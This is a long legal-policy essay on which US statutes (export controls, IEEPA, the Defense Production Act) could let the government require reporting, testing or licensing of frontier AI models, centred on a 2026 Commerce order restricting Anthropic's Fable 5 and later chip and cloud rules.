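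Older BIS guidance supports the developers. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to create controlled technology and sends that technology abroad, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. But that customer did the technical work, whereas a model supplies much of the substance of its answer, so an AI developer seems closer to a consultant than to a company renting out computing power.

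Treating a model's outputs as exports is the government's best theory for controlling what hosted models do, but it would justify only a narrow rule. Commerce could require a licence before a model gives controlled answers to certain users. To cut off every foreigner, whatever they ask, Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters cannot separate controlled answers from the rest, a claim Anthropic disputed. There is also no output to export until someone asks the model a question. Harvard Law Review adds that the June letter concerned the models, not their outputs, and identified no controlled item to which dangerous outputs would relate.

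### Hosted access

To defend the June order in full, the government would have to show that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is itself an export. The Harvard Law Review calls this "a considerable stretch". A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the design. BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

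A rival can distil a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If access to a model lets a rival copy its abilities, the government could argue that providing access also transfers the technology.

Harvard Law Review replies that a skilled programmer can likewise reconstruct source code from object code, though with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. This reply works well for a foreign user in Boston but less well for one in Berlin, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. A more basic objection, which applies to both users, is that distillation takes a deliberate campaign of questions, and most chatbot users are not conducting one.

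Commerce's guidance also counts against treating remote access as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. An agency can change its guidance, but a change this large, announced in a private letter to one company, would have been hard to defend.

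### Published models

The regulations do not apply to "published" software, which the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. This exemption looks like a doubtful defence for Anthropic, because customers could use Fable 5 but could not obtain or share a copy. The model's individual answers are not published either, according to Just Security, because it writes each for one recipient. Harvard Law Review considers the defence plausible because so many people were using the model.

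The exclusion fits open-weight models much better. Export law largely doesn't reach weights that anyone can download, but it can still apply to weights a developer keeps on guarded servers. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology from foreign militaries, yet published models are the easiest to obtain and the hardest to recall.

The exclusion for published material doesn't cover a model's weights until the developer publishes them, so Commerce could send a letter the day before a planned release and demand a licence. It could also rewrite the exclusion to leave out powerful models, as it has for some encryption software. The regulations can cover encryption source code on a disk even though they exclude the same code in a printed book. In the 1990s that difference led to the main court rulings on whether the government may license the publication of code.

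### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. The majority held that his source code was protected speech because programmers use such code to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing rules an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for an answer and barred courts from reviewing a refusal.

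The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the court could decide again.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but it gave more weight to what code makes machines do. The government may regulate that function if the regulation serves an important interest and burdens no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider under the amended export rules.

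Neither ruling clearly covers model weights. Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code, whereas people don't read a model's billions of numbers to learn its developer's ideas. The *Bernstein* majority also stressed that it was not treating all software as expression. A developer could argue that it publishes weights for scientists to study, which would make its case more like Junger's, but the government would answer that most people download weights to run the model.

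A model's answers look more like speech, because they are mostly text that people want to read. American users who lost Fable 5 could have argued that the order kept them from receiving information. The order also had some of the faults that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless", and Lutnick gave it no end date.

Legion raised a statutory version of the same argument. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. The Export Control Reform Act adopts this limit in § 4813(b), which bars Commerce from controlling items that IEEPA exempts, although Harvard Law Review treats export-control law as lacking it. Legion would still have had to show that a model or its answers are informational materials, and the exemption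 does not cover some exports already controlled for security reasons.

### What a court could review

A developer challenging an export-control decision would have trouble getting a court to consider all of its arguments, even good ones. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024) exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Commerce need not seek comments before it acts unless the export statute requires it, and a company cannot use the APA to argue that a decision was arbitrary or badly reasoned.

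Export licensing's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would have made the June order much harder to challenge in court than the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, which Judge Lin ruled unlawful partly under the APA. Suits under the National Environmental Policy Act also depend on the APA, so the exemption probably prevents anyone from suing to demand an environmental review of an export licence.

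A company can still bring two kinds of challenge. One is that the government violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing the company's speech, as Lin found the Pentagon had done. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Both would have helped Anthropic make that case. In response, the government could point to a specific technical finding from one of Anthropic's partners.

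A company can also claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, but courts rarely accept this claim. The Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Because this test is harder for the company to meet, Commerce could survive it even if a court would find, on an ordinary reading of the statute, that hosted access is not an export.

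Legion hoped to strengthen its claim with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Switching off a model used by hundreds of millions of people would be a good test of the doctrine. Judges may be more hesitant to apply it when the government acts on a specific security threat.

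### A review built into the licence

In June, the Commerce Department carried out a kind of safety review in the wrong order. It restricted the models first, then its staff examined the safeguards with Anthropic, and the company regained its licence-free status after fixing them. The Export Control Reform Act provides most of the tools for conducting such a review properly.

Commerce could first list frontier models by rule, so that every developer above the same technical threshold faced the same requirement. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list while officials work out a permanent one. The Act lets Commerce require information from applicants, so the department could demand CAISI's test results, a description of the safeguards and a plan for protecting the weights. The State, Defense and Energy departments could then comment. Congress has said it wants decisions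 on most licence applications within about 30 days, and the Act requires Commerce to give reasons for a refusal.

Commerce could attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the developer to screen foreign customers, block certain kinds of help with hacking, report serious bypasses and submit each major new version for testing. It can suspend or revoke the licence if the developer breaks these terms. It could also grant a standing exception to any developer that completes the tests, which would remove the need for a separate application for each customer. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make such a system easier to defend under the First Amendment than the June letter.

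A review of frontier AI fits the subject matter of an export licence better than that of a wetlands permit or an office-software contract. The Act's stated purposes include keeping American technology out of foreign weapons programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, so Commerce can lawfully ask whether a model would help with either.

Commerce would still have to show that the control would be useful. The Act tells officials to use export controls only as far as necessary, and states that one country's controls are less effective when foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce the reported finding include Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. A licence requirement based on abilities that Chinese models already have would mostly send customers to those models.

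The timing of a review depends on what the Commerce Department controls. A developer would need a licence for foreign customers only after training a model, and perhaps only after releasing it in the United States. If Commerce listed model weights, review could come sooner, because the developer would need permission before foreign researchers handled them, possibly in the middle of a training run. Just Security describes the plans that universities and defence companies already use to manage foreign staff, which include background checks, computer security and logs of who uses what. If a licence required logs like these, the government could use them to see how a developer was using an unreleased model internally. The developer could instead keep foreign researchers away from its best models, but it could then lose some of its best people.

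The main legal question is still whether hosted access counts as an export. If it doesn't, a licence can cover foreign copies of the weights, access by foreign staff and perhaps some dangerous answers, but not ordinary use by foreign customers. Congress could settle this by adding hosted access to the definition of an export.

### Models that stay at home

Even with that change, a developer would need no export licence for a model that stays in the United States and is never released to a foreign person, however dangerous the model is. The developer could, for example, train the model in Texas, let only citizens and permanent residents work on it, and sell it only to Americans inside the country whose status it has checked. Passing the model from one American company to another would not count as an "in-country transfer" either, because the Act uses that term for transfers inside foreign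 countries.

The June order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can reliably check nationality, it could respond to another such order by blocking only foreigners. The model would then remain available to American criminals, who could misuse it as easily as foreign ones.

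The Act lets the government require licences for a few kinds of activity by Americans even when they export nothing, including support for chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. That power is meant for people who help particular weapons programmes or foreign services. Using it to license an ordinary American's access to a general-purpose model would stretch the law further than Commerce tried to in June.

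A developer could build a model it considered too dangerous to sell and use it only to speed up its own research. The developer would not have to apply for an export licence as long as the weights stayed in the United States and everyone with access was a US person.

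## Rules for companies that rent out computing power

Even a developer that keeps its model away from foreigners needs computing power to train it, and many developers rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider learns of a large order before the model exists, so a rule on rentals could alert officials to a training run in time to ask about it. Most purchases and export licences come too late for that. So far, the government has only tried to regulate rentals by foreign customers.

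### Identity checks and training reports

President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), near the end of his first term to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers to carry out attacks. According to Steptoe's *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers*, the order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers check and record who their foreign customers are, and to work with other agencies on "special measures", meaning restrictions on foreign people or countries that use American cloud services for hacking.

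Commerce asked for early comments that September but proposed nothing for two years (Mayer Brown, 2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 then told Commerce to cover AI training too, and in January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

The identity checks resembled those banks carry out. Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers, verifying the information they gave and keeping records. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the duties would also have applied to foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on.

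Under the narrower reporting duty, a provider would have had to tell Commerce when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could result in training a large AI model with abilities useful for hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included wilful blindness, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to look. Biden's order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very powerful cluster in one data centre. At a minimum, the report had to identify the customer and disclose the training run.

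This proposal would not have required customers to get permission to train a model. A report, like the property developers' filings in *Flint Ridge*, gives officials information without requiring them to decide anything. Only the special measures would have let Commerce block or limit a customer's access.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in effect, but Commerce does not appear to have finalised either part of the proposal.

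### What IEEPA allows

The Department of Commerce (2024) cited IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, as the legal basis for both orders. IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents use this power routinely. The Institute for Law & AI cites a count in which IEEPA was the only or main statute used in 65 of the 71 emergencies presidents declared since 1976.

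Because IEEPA covers services, it suits cloud rules better than export law does. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. IEEPA also expressly allows the president to demand records and reports about the transactions it covers.

IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest excludes most of the relevant transactions, such as a California developer renting chips from a Seattle company. The government might argue that the developer's foreign shareholders satisfy the requirement. Courts have sometimes read "interest" broadly, and in 2002 the Seventh Circuit let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets partly because foreigners were meant to benefit from them. But if any foreign shareholder were enough, IEEPA would cover the domestic business of almost every large American company, and I doubt a court would accept that.

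The emergency also limits what officials can ask about, because a president may use IEEPA only against the threat named in the declaration. The 2024 proposal focused on models that could help with cyberattacks because it relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over hacking from abroad. That emergency would have been a poor basis for asking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A president could declare a new emergency about AI, but would struggle to describe a model that Americans built in the United States as a threat from abroad.

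IEEPA's protection for "informational materials" probably would not prevent identity checks, since checking a customer's name doesn't block any information. It would matter more for a bolder proposal in the Institute for Law & AI's memo to make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas. In 2020 Commerce used IEEPA to ban American companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban, in part because it would have indirectly restricted the material that users share. A developer could argue that an evaluation requirement would indirectly restrict a chatbot's answers in a similar way. The argument is weaker for training, since people don't communicate through training runs.

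### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this does not include taxing them. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary tools for reading a statute were enough.

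The ruling largely preserves IEEPA's traditional uses, such as freezing assets and banning transactions. Identity checks and training reports should be fairly safe too, because "investigate" is one of the powers Congress listed. A president would have a much harder time basing a full licensing system for frontier AI on the word "regulate". The justices refused to find a major economic power in that word, and three of them would probably demand clearer permission from Congress.

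### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Commerce based its latest rule on export law, so the rule needs no declared emergency and the tariff decision does not affect it. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions this way. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for skipping advance notice and comment.

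The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows BIS's older advice on cloud computing without fully reversing it. BIS managed this by attaching the licence requirement to the chips instead of the rental. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule, a company needs a licence when all of these are true:

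- it exports or reexports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country;
- it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- the data centre provides those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

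A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a very small number for a frontier developer. At 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2024 proposal's training reports would have.

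Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. The rule can also apply when operators switch chips already abroad to serving covered customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Operators whose data centres already served covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

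The rules barely affect an American developer that trains in the United States, because it is not a covered customer and its chips never leave the country. The new licence requirement also does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas, since nobody has to export anything.

The rule could affect American developers' work abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but excludes qualifying companies with US headquarters if the exporter files reports. A developer that runs its model for Chinese-owned businesses from a foreign data centre might also be providing computing power "for" them, although that word could be read differently.

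The same rule formally deleted the AI diffusion rule's control-list entry for model weights, which settles the disagreement over whether that entry still existed. Commerce has tightened its control over foreign use of chips but no longer has a general listing for the models trained on them.

Commerce could still use the new licences to learn about training abroad. Under a rule that BIS issued in January 2026 on certain chip sales to China, applicants must show that the recipient screens out unauthorised remote users. They must also list remote users in China and seven other places, including users whose parent companies have headquarters there. Commerce could ask applicants under the November rule for a similar list, along with what each customer plans to train. This would be a modest review of Chinese developers' work, but it would reveal nothing about American models.

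### The Remote Access Security Act

The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate would also have to pass the bill before it could change the rules.

The bill would let Commerce regulate the rental itself, wherever the chips are. Commerce could then require a licence before a Chinese company rented a cluster in Texas, a case the November rule does not seem to cover. It could also attach conditions, such as a description of the planned model or a safety test before the customer copies the weights abroad. An American company renting the same cluster would still not need a licence.

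### What a rental can reveal

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the customer can perform at most about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. At 40 per cent of top speed, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold in Biden's order. The provider can calculate this from the booking before training starts. It also knows who is paying and where the chips are.

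A cloud provider can't be sure from a booking whether a customer is training a frontier model. The same chips could answer questions for millions of chatbot users, train a hundred small models or simulate the weather. Network traffic and power use may give clues, but customers expect providers not to look inside their work. A customer can also split its work between several providers so that none of them sees the total.

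It is even harder to tell from a rental record what the model will be able to do. Its abilities depend on the data, methods and later training, and even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what they are. Two customers could use the same amount of computing power and end up with models that pose very different risks.

Regulators could require computing providers to ask their customers for more information. The AI diffusion rule did this in a small way. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that providers at risk of aiding an export violation were meant to ask whether the customer planned to export its trained model. But providers would have had little way to check the answer.

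A rental rule would be most useful for helping officials know when to expect a large new model. A separate duty could then require the customer to give CAISI the model for testing. A licence condition might impose that duty on foreign customers, but the government has no comparable licence for American customers, and conditions in its own cloud contracts cover only the services it buys.

### Developers that don't rent

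Even if Congress extended these rules to American customers, they would miss some of the largest developers, because when a company trains models in its own data centres, there is no customer to identify or rental contract to report. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres. Meta also trains in data centres it owns, and xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis for its own models.

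The 2024 proposal had this gap in its definitions. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the proposal's definition of a cloud product as something "offered to a consumer" that provides processing, storage or other basic computing resources. A company training a model for itself offers nothing to a consumer. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity might also fall outside the definition, because it provides no processing. Whether the proposal covered a campus like the one planned in Ohio could therefore depend on which company supplied the chips, SB Energy or OpenAI.

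A provider that has invested in its customer at least has a contract with a separate company. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it. But a provider that profits from its customer's success has a reason to interpret a reporting duty narrowly. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 suggest that an investor will not always stay silent about a customer's problems, but Amazon found the weakness by testing the finished model, and rental records would not have shown it.

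A better rule would put the reporting duty on whoever controls a large cluster, whether they rent it out or use it themselves. Google would then report its own training runs as well as its customers'. IEEPA can't support such a duty for purely domestic training, and export law doesn't apply because nothing is exported. The Biden administration turned to the Defense Production Act instead.

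## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) can apply to a developer that trains on its own chips, exports nothing and never sells to the government. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry to supply the military. Congress let four of the original seven titles expire in 1953, including those that authorized the government to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Titles I, III and VII remain.

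All three titles of the act serve the "national defense", a phrase Congress has repeatedly widened. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives the current definition, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that could help someone attack a power grid plausibly falls under infrastructure protection. But the president still needs a specific power in one of the three titles to make the developer act.

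### Title I: priority orders

Title I lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of their other work. An agency rates each contract DO or DX, and the company must perform DX contracts first, then DO contracts, then everything else. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used these ratings to get masks and ventilators made on the government's timetable.

For an AI developer, a rated order would most likely mean serving an agency first when computing power is short. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this kind of prioritization as well established and notes that the government already uses it for software. The company can't charge the agency more than it charges comparable customers, or impose different terms.

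To test a model, CAISI could try placing a rated order for access to it. This should work if the developer already sells access to the model. But CAISI would learn more by testing a model before release, and federal regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The Commerce Department can override that default, though a developer would then argue that the Act doesn't let the government order a product nobody sells.

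Title I also gives the president two broader powers: to require a company to accept a contract, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. During the Korean War, the government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has made little use of them since. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as one such use, but the Institute for Law & AI considers the allocation power unused since the end of the Cold War.

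The Institute describes how Commerce could use allocation as a partial licensing system for AI. The department could reserve scarce chips for developers that met its safety requirements, or order other developers to put different work ahead of training frontier models. This is the closest the Act comes to a power to delay a model, but the Institute calls such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Before rationing a material across the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. Advanced chips might meet that test in a shortage, but it would be harder to meet if the government didn't need the chips itself and only wanted to keep them from a careless developer.

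### Title III: money for production

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that can expand the supply of something the military needs. Companies can decline these offers, so a testing requirement attached to the money would bind only developers that accept it.

Most of the recent money has so far gone to energy projects. Congress set aside $1 billion for the Act in July 2025. The Energy Department has earmarked up to $425 million of it for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In October 2026 the department added up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to its *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart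 American Refinery* (2026). Some of the electricity may eventually reach data centres, but the recipients don't train models. The $1 billion is about 1 per cent of the private investment planned for the Paducah campus.

The Defense Department has also used Title III to buy shares, which could matter more. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, putting it on course to become the rare-earths company's largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not explicitly mention buying shares. If the department bought shares in an AI developer, it would have to negotiate any right to see the developer's safety tests, as with the government's Intel stake. It has asked Congress for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, so it may have more to offer in such negotiations.

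### Title VII: surveys and voluntary agreements

Section 705 of the Act, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). Officials can require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, according to FindLaw. The prison term would concern a frontier developer's executives more than the fine, which would be trivial for the company.

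The information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs export controls, has mostly used the section to survey industries that supply the military. In 2003 Congress confirmed that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Defense Department would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations on what was holding back 3D printing. As of 2024, BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994.

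Section 708 covers voluntary agreements between companies, which need government approval. A company acting under such an agreement has a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use these agreements to share findings about dangerous abilities, adopt common safety standards or decide together how quickly to increase the size of training runs.

Before companies can negotiate an agreement, the president or a delegated official must find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. President Trump made a finding in those words about munitions in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not reasonably achieve the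 same purpose. Section 708 can make cooperation legally safer, but it does not let the government force a developer to join.

### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Act to require regular reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly, general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Until Commerce set a permanent threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

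Developers had to report three things:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from interference;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they were guarding them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. This filled the gap left by the proposed cloud rule, because a company had to report a cluster whether it rented the chips to others or used them itself.

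The order did not name the section it relied on, but the Institute concludes that it was mainly section 705. Commerce said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. A developer would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned within the next six months. BIS would then have sent the developer questions to answer within 30 days.

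Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule. But the revocation did not change section 705, so a president could require the reports again without a new act of Congress while that section remains in force.

The six-month notice was the best part of the proposal for anyone who wanted early review, because federal officials would have heard about a model before training started. No purchasing contract or ordinary export licence would guarantee that. The developer also could not have avoided the duty to give notice by turning down a federal benefit.

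### A survey of one training run

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the 2023 threshold. On 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the run would take about 87 days. BIS sends the company a survey before training begins and asks for an update when the model is finished. The law is untested on most of the questions below, so the answers are estimates.

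| BIS asks for | Must the developer provide it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of the run, its location and the supplier of the chips | Yes | This is ordinary information about industrial capacity |
| Who can access the weights, and how the company protects them | Probably | The military may rely on the technology, and a theft could help an enemy |
| Results of tests the company has already run on hacking or weapons | Probably | Homeland security and infrastructure protection are part of national defence |
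| Results of a new test that BIS has designed | Doubtful | Demanding existing information is different from ordering an experiment |
| A copy of the model for federal testing | Doubtful | BIS would have to argue that running the model is an inspection of property |
| A forecast of how many jobs the model will replace | Probably not | The link to administering the Act is weak |

The developer could also object that the government already has the information. Section 705 requires officials to first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If the company had given its test results to CAISI, BIS might have to get them from CAISI. Either way, the results are confidential, and officials generally can't publish them unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence.

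Suppose the update reveals that the model can break into well-defended company networks, and the developer reports this truthfully and releases the model the next day. The developer has not broken section 705, because the offence is refusing to answer. The section sets no safety standard for the model and gives no official the power to approve or postpone its release. Officials could warn network operators, try to persuade the company to wait, or send an "is informed" letter restricting foreign access, but they could not use the survey to stop an American from using the model.

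BIS might try to get round this by requiring test results at least 60 days before release. That would be a waiting period in practice, though BIS would call it a reporting deadline. A short waiting period might survive a legal challenge if BIS could explain why it needed the information in advance, such as to protect the power grid. A long one would look like an attempt to control releases, and making the developer wait until BIS was satisfied would amount to requiring a licence.

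### The threat to compel Anthropic

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic provide Claude without its usage limits, a much bigger step than Biden's reporting requirement. He would have done this by declaring the company essential to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that such a declaration is hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat.

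Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so no court has decided whether he could. The day after the threat, Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, and that whether the Act allowed such an order depended on what Hegseth was asking for.

The easier demand would have been for the same model without its contractual limits. The government would say it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic would say it didn't sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the government was demanding a new product. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's very broad wording arguably favours the government.

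A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, argues that if Congress had wanted companies to accept orders for things they don't normally supply, it would have said so clearly. Some federal agencies read the Act more broadly, and the government could also point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Forced retraining would also raise free-speech questions if training a model counts as an editorial choice.

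A demand for safety testing would fit Title I less well than either of these. Hegseth wanted a service for the military, whereas an official who wants a developer to test a model before selling it to the public is trying to change how the company treats its other customers. The official could describe the testing as a service and order it, but developers mostly test their own models for themselves and may not offer testing as a product. Even if the order succeeded, the government would get only a test report.

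The threat may have been useful to Hegseth whether or not it was lawful. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get what they want without using a power, because they might have it. But such threats can also weaken support for the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the DPA against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it.

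### Can the Act require vetting?

A 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI lists the Defense Production Act (DPA) among its "particularly promising" authorities for overseeing frontier AI. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the Act is an unlikely legal basis for making developers submit models for federal vetting. They differ partly because the Institute was mostly discussing reporting requirements, while Ball and Frazier were responding to news that the Trump administration was considering a review system in which the government would get models first. The Institute also accepts that a comprehensive licensing system would need new legislation.

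They still disagree about how closely the information must relate to defence production. The Institute gives weight to the broad definition of national defence, citing federal guidance that Title I can be used against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, all of which frontier models might make worse. It also rejects the objection that the Act is about production and can't support restrictions, calling this and similar arguments legally dubious.

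Ball and Frazier want a clearer connection to a specific defence effort or to the country's industrial base. They see Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act. In their view, section 705 lets officials look for weak points in supply chains but not conduct a general inquiry into a model's dangers. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

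The Institute has the better argument about reports. Congress wrote section 705 broadly and amended it in 2003 to say that the power *includes* industry studies, which implies that it covers other things too. Officials also need to know what a model can do if they might one day order it for the military. But the Institute concedes that Biden's reporting requirement was unusual. Earlier surveys collected information once, whereas his order required reports indefinitely. When President George H. W. Bush signed an extension of the Act in 1992, he objected that peacetime surveys of this kind would "intrude inappropriately" on business.

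Ball and Frazier's argument about vetting is stronger. Vetting would require a company to hand over an unreleased model and wait for permission to sell it. The government would then be deciding what the company may do, not just collecting information, as it does when a company reports test results. Section 705 does not give officials that power, however broadly a court reads "national defense".

### The major questions doctrine

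The major questions doctrine gives courts another reason to reject compulsory vetting under the Act. The doctrine requires clear permission from Congress, not just a plausible reading of ambiguous words, for decisions of great economic and political importance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had used the Clean Air Act to set power-plant emission limits that assumed a national shift from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency 6–3. The majority was suspicious because the EPA had found a very large new power in a little-used part of an old statute, and because Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programmes. The Court therefore treated the question as major and looked for clear permission in the statute, but found none.

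An ordinary survey under section 705 should easily survive a legal challenge, because it burdens a developer relatively little and Congress expressly authorised the collection of information. The quarterly reports Biden required would probably survive too, although a developer could argue that an indefinite reporting duty was the first step towards regulating the whole industry.

A system for approving models before release would resemble the rule in *West Virginia*. It would affect a huge industry and hundreds of millions of users, and it would rely on a provision that officials have mostly used for surveys and that nobody has used this way in more than 70 years. A court would probably treat the question as major, and section 705 has no language about approving products.

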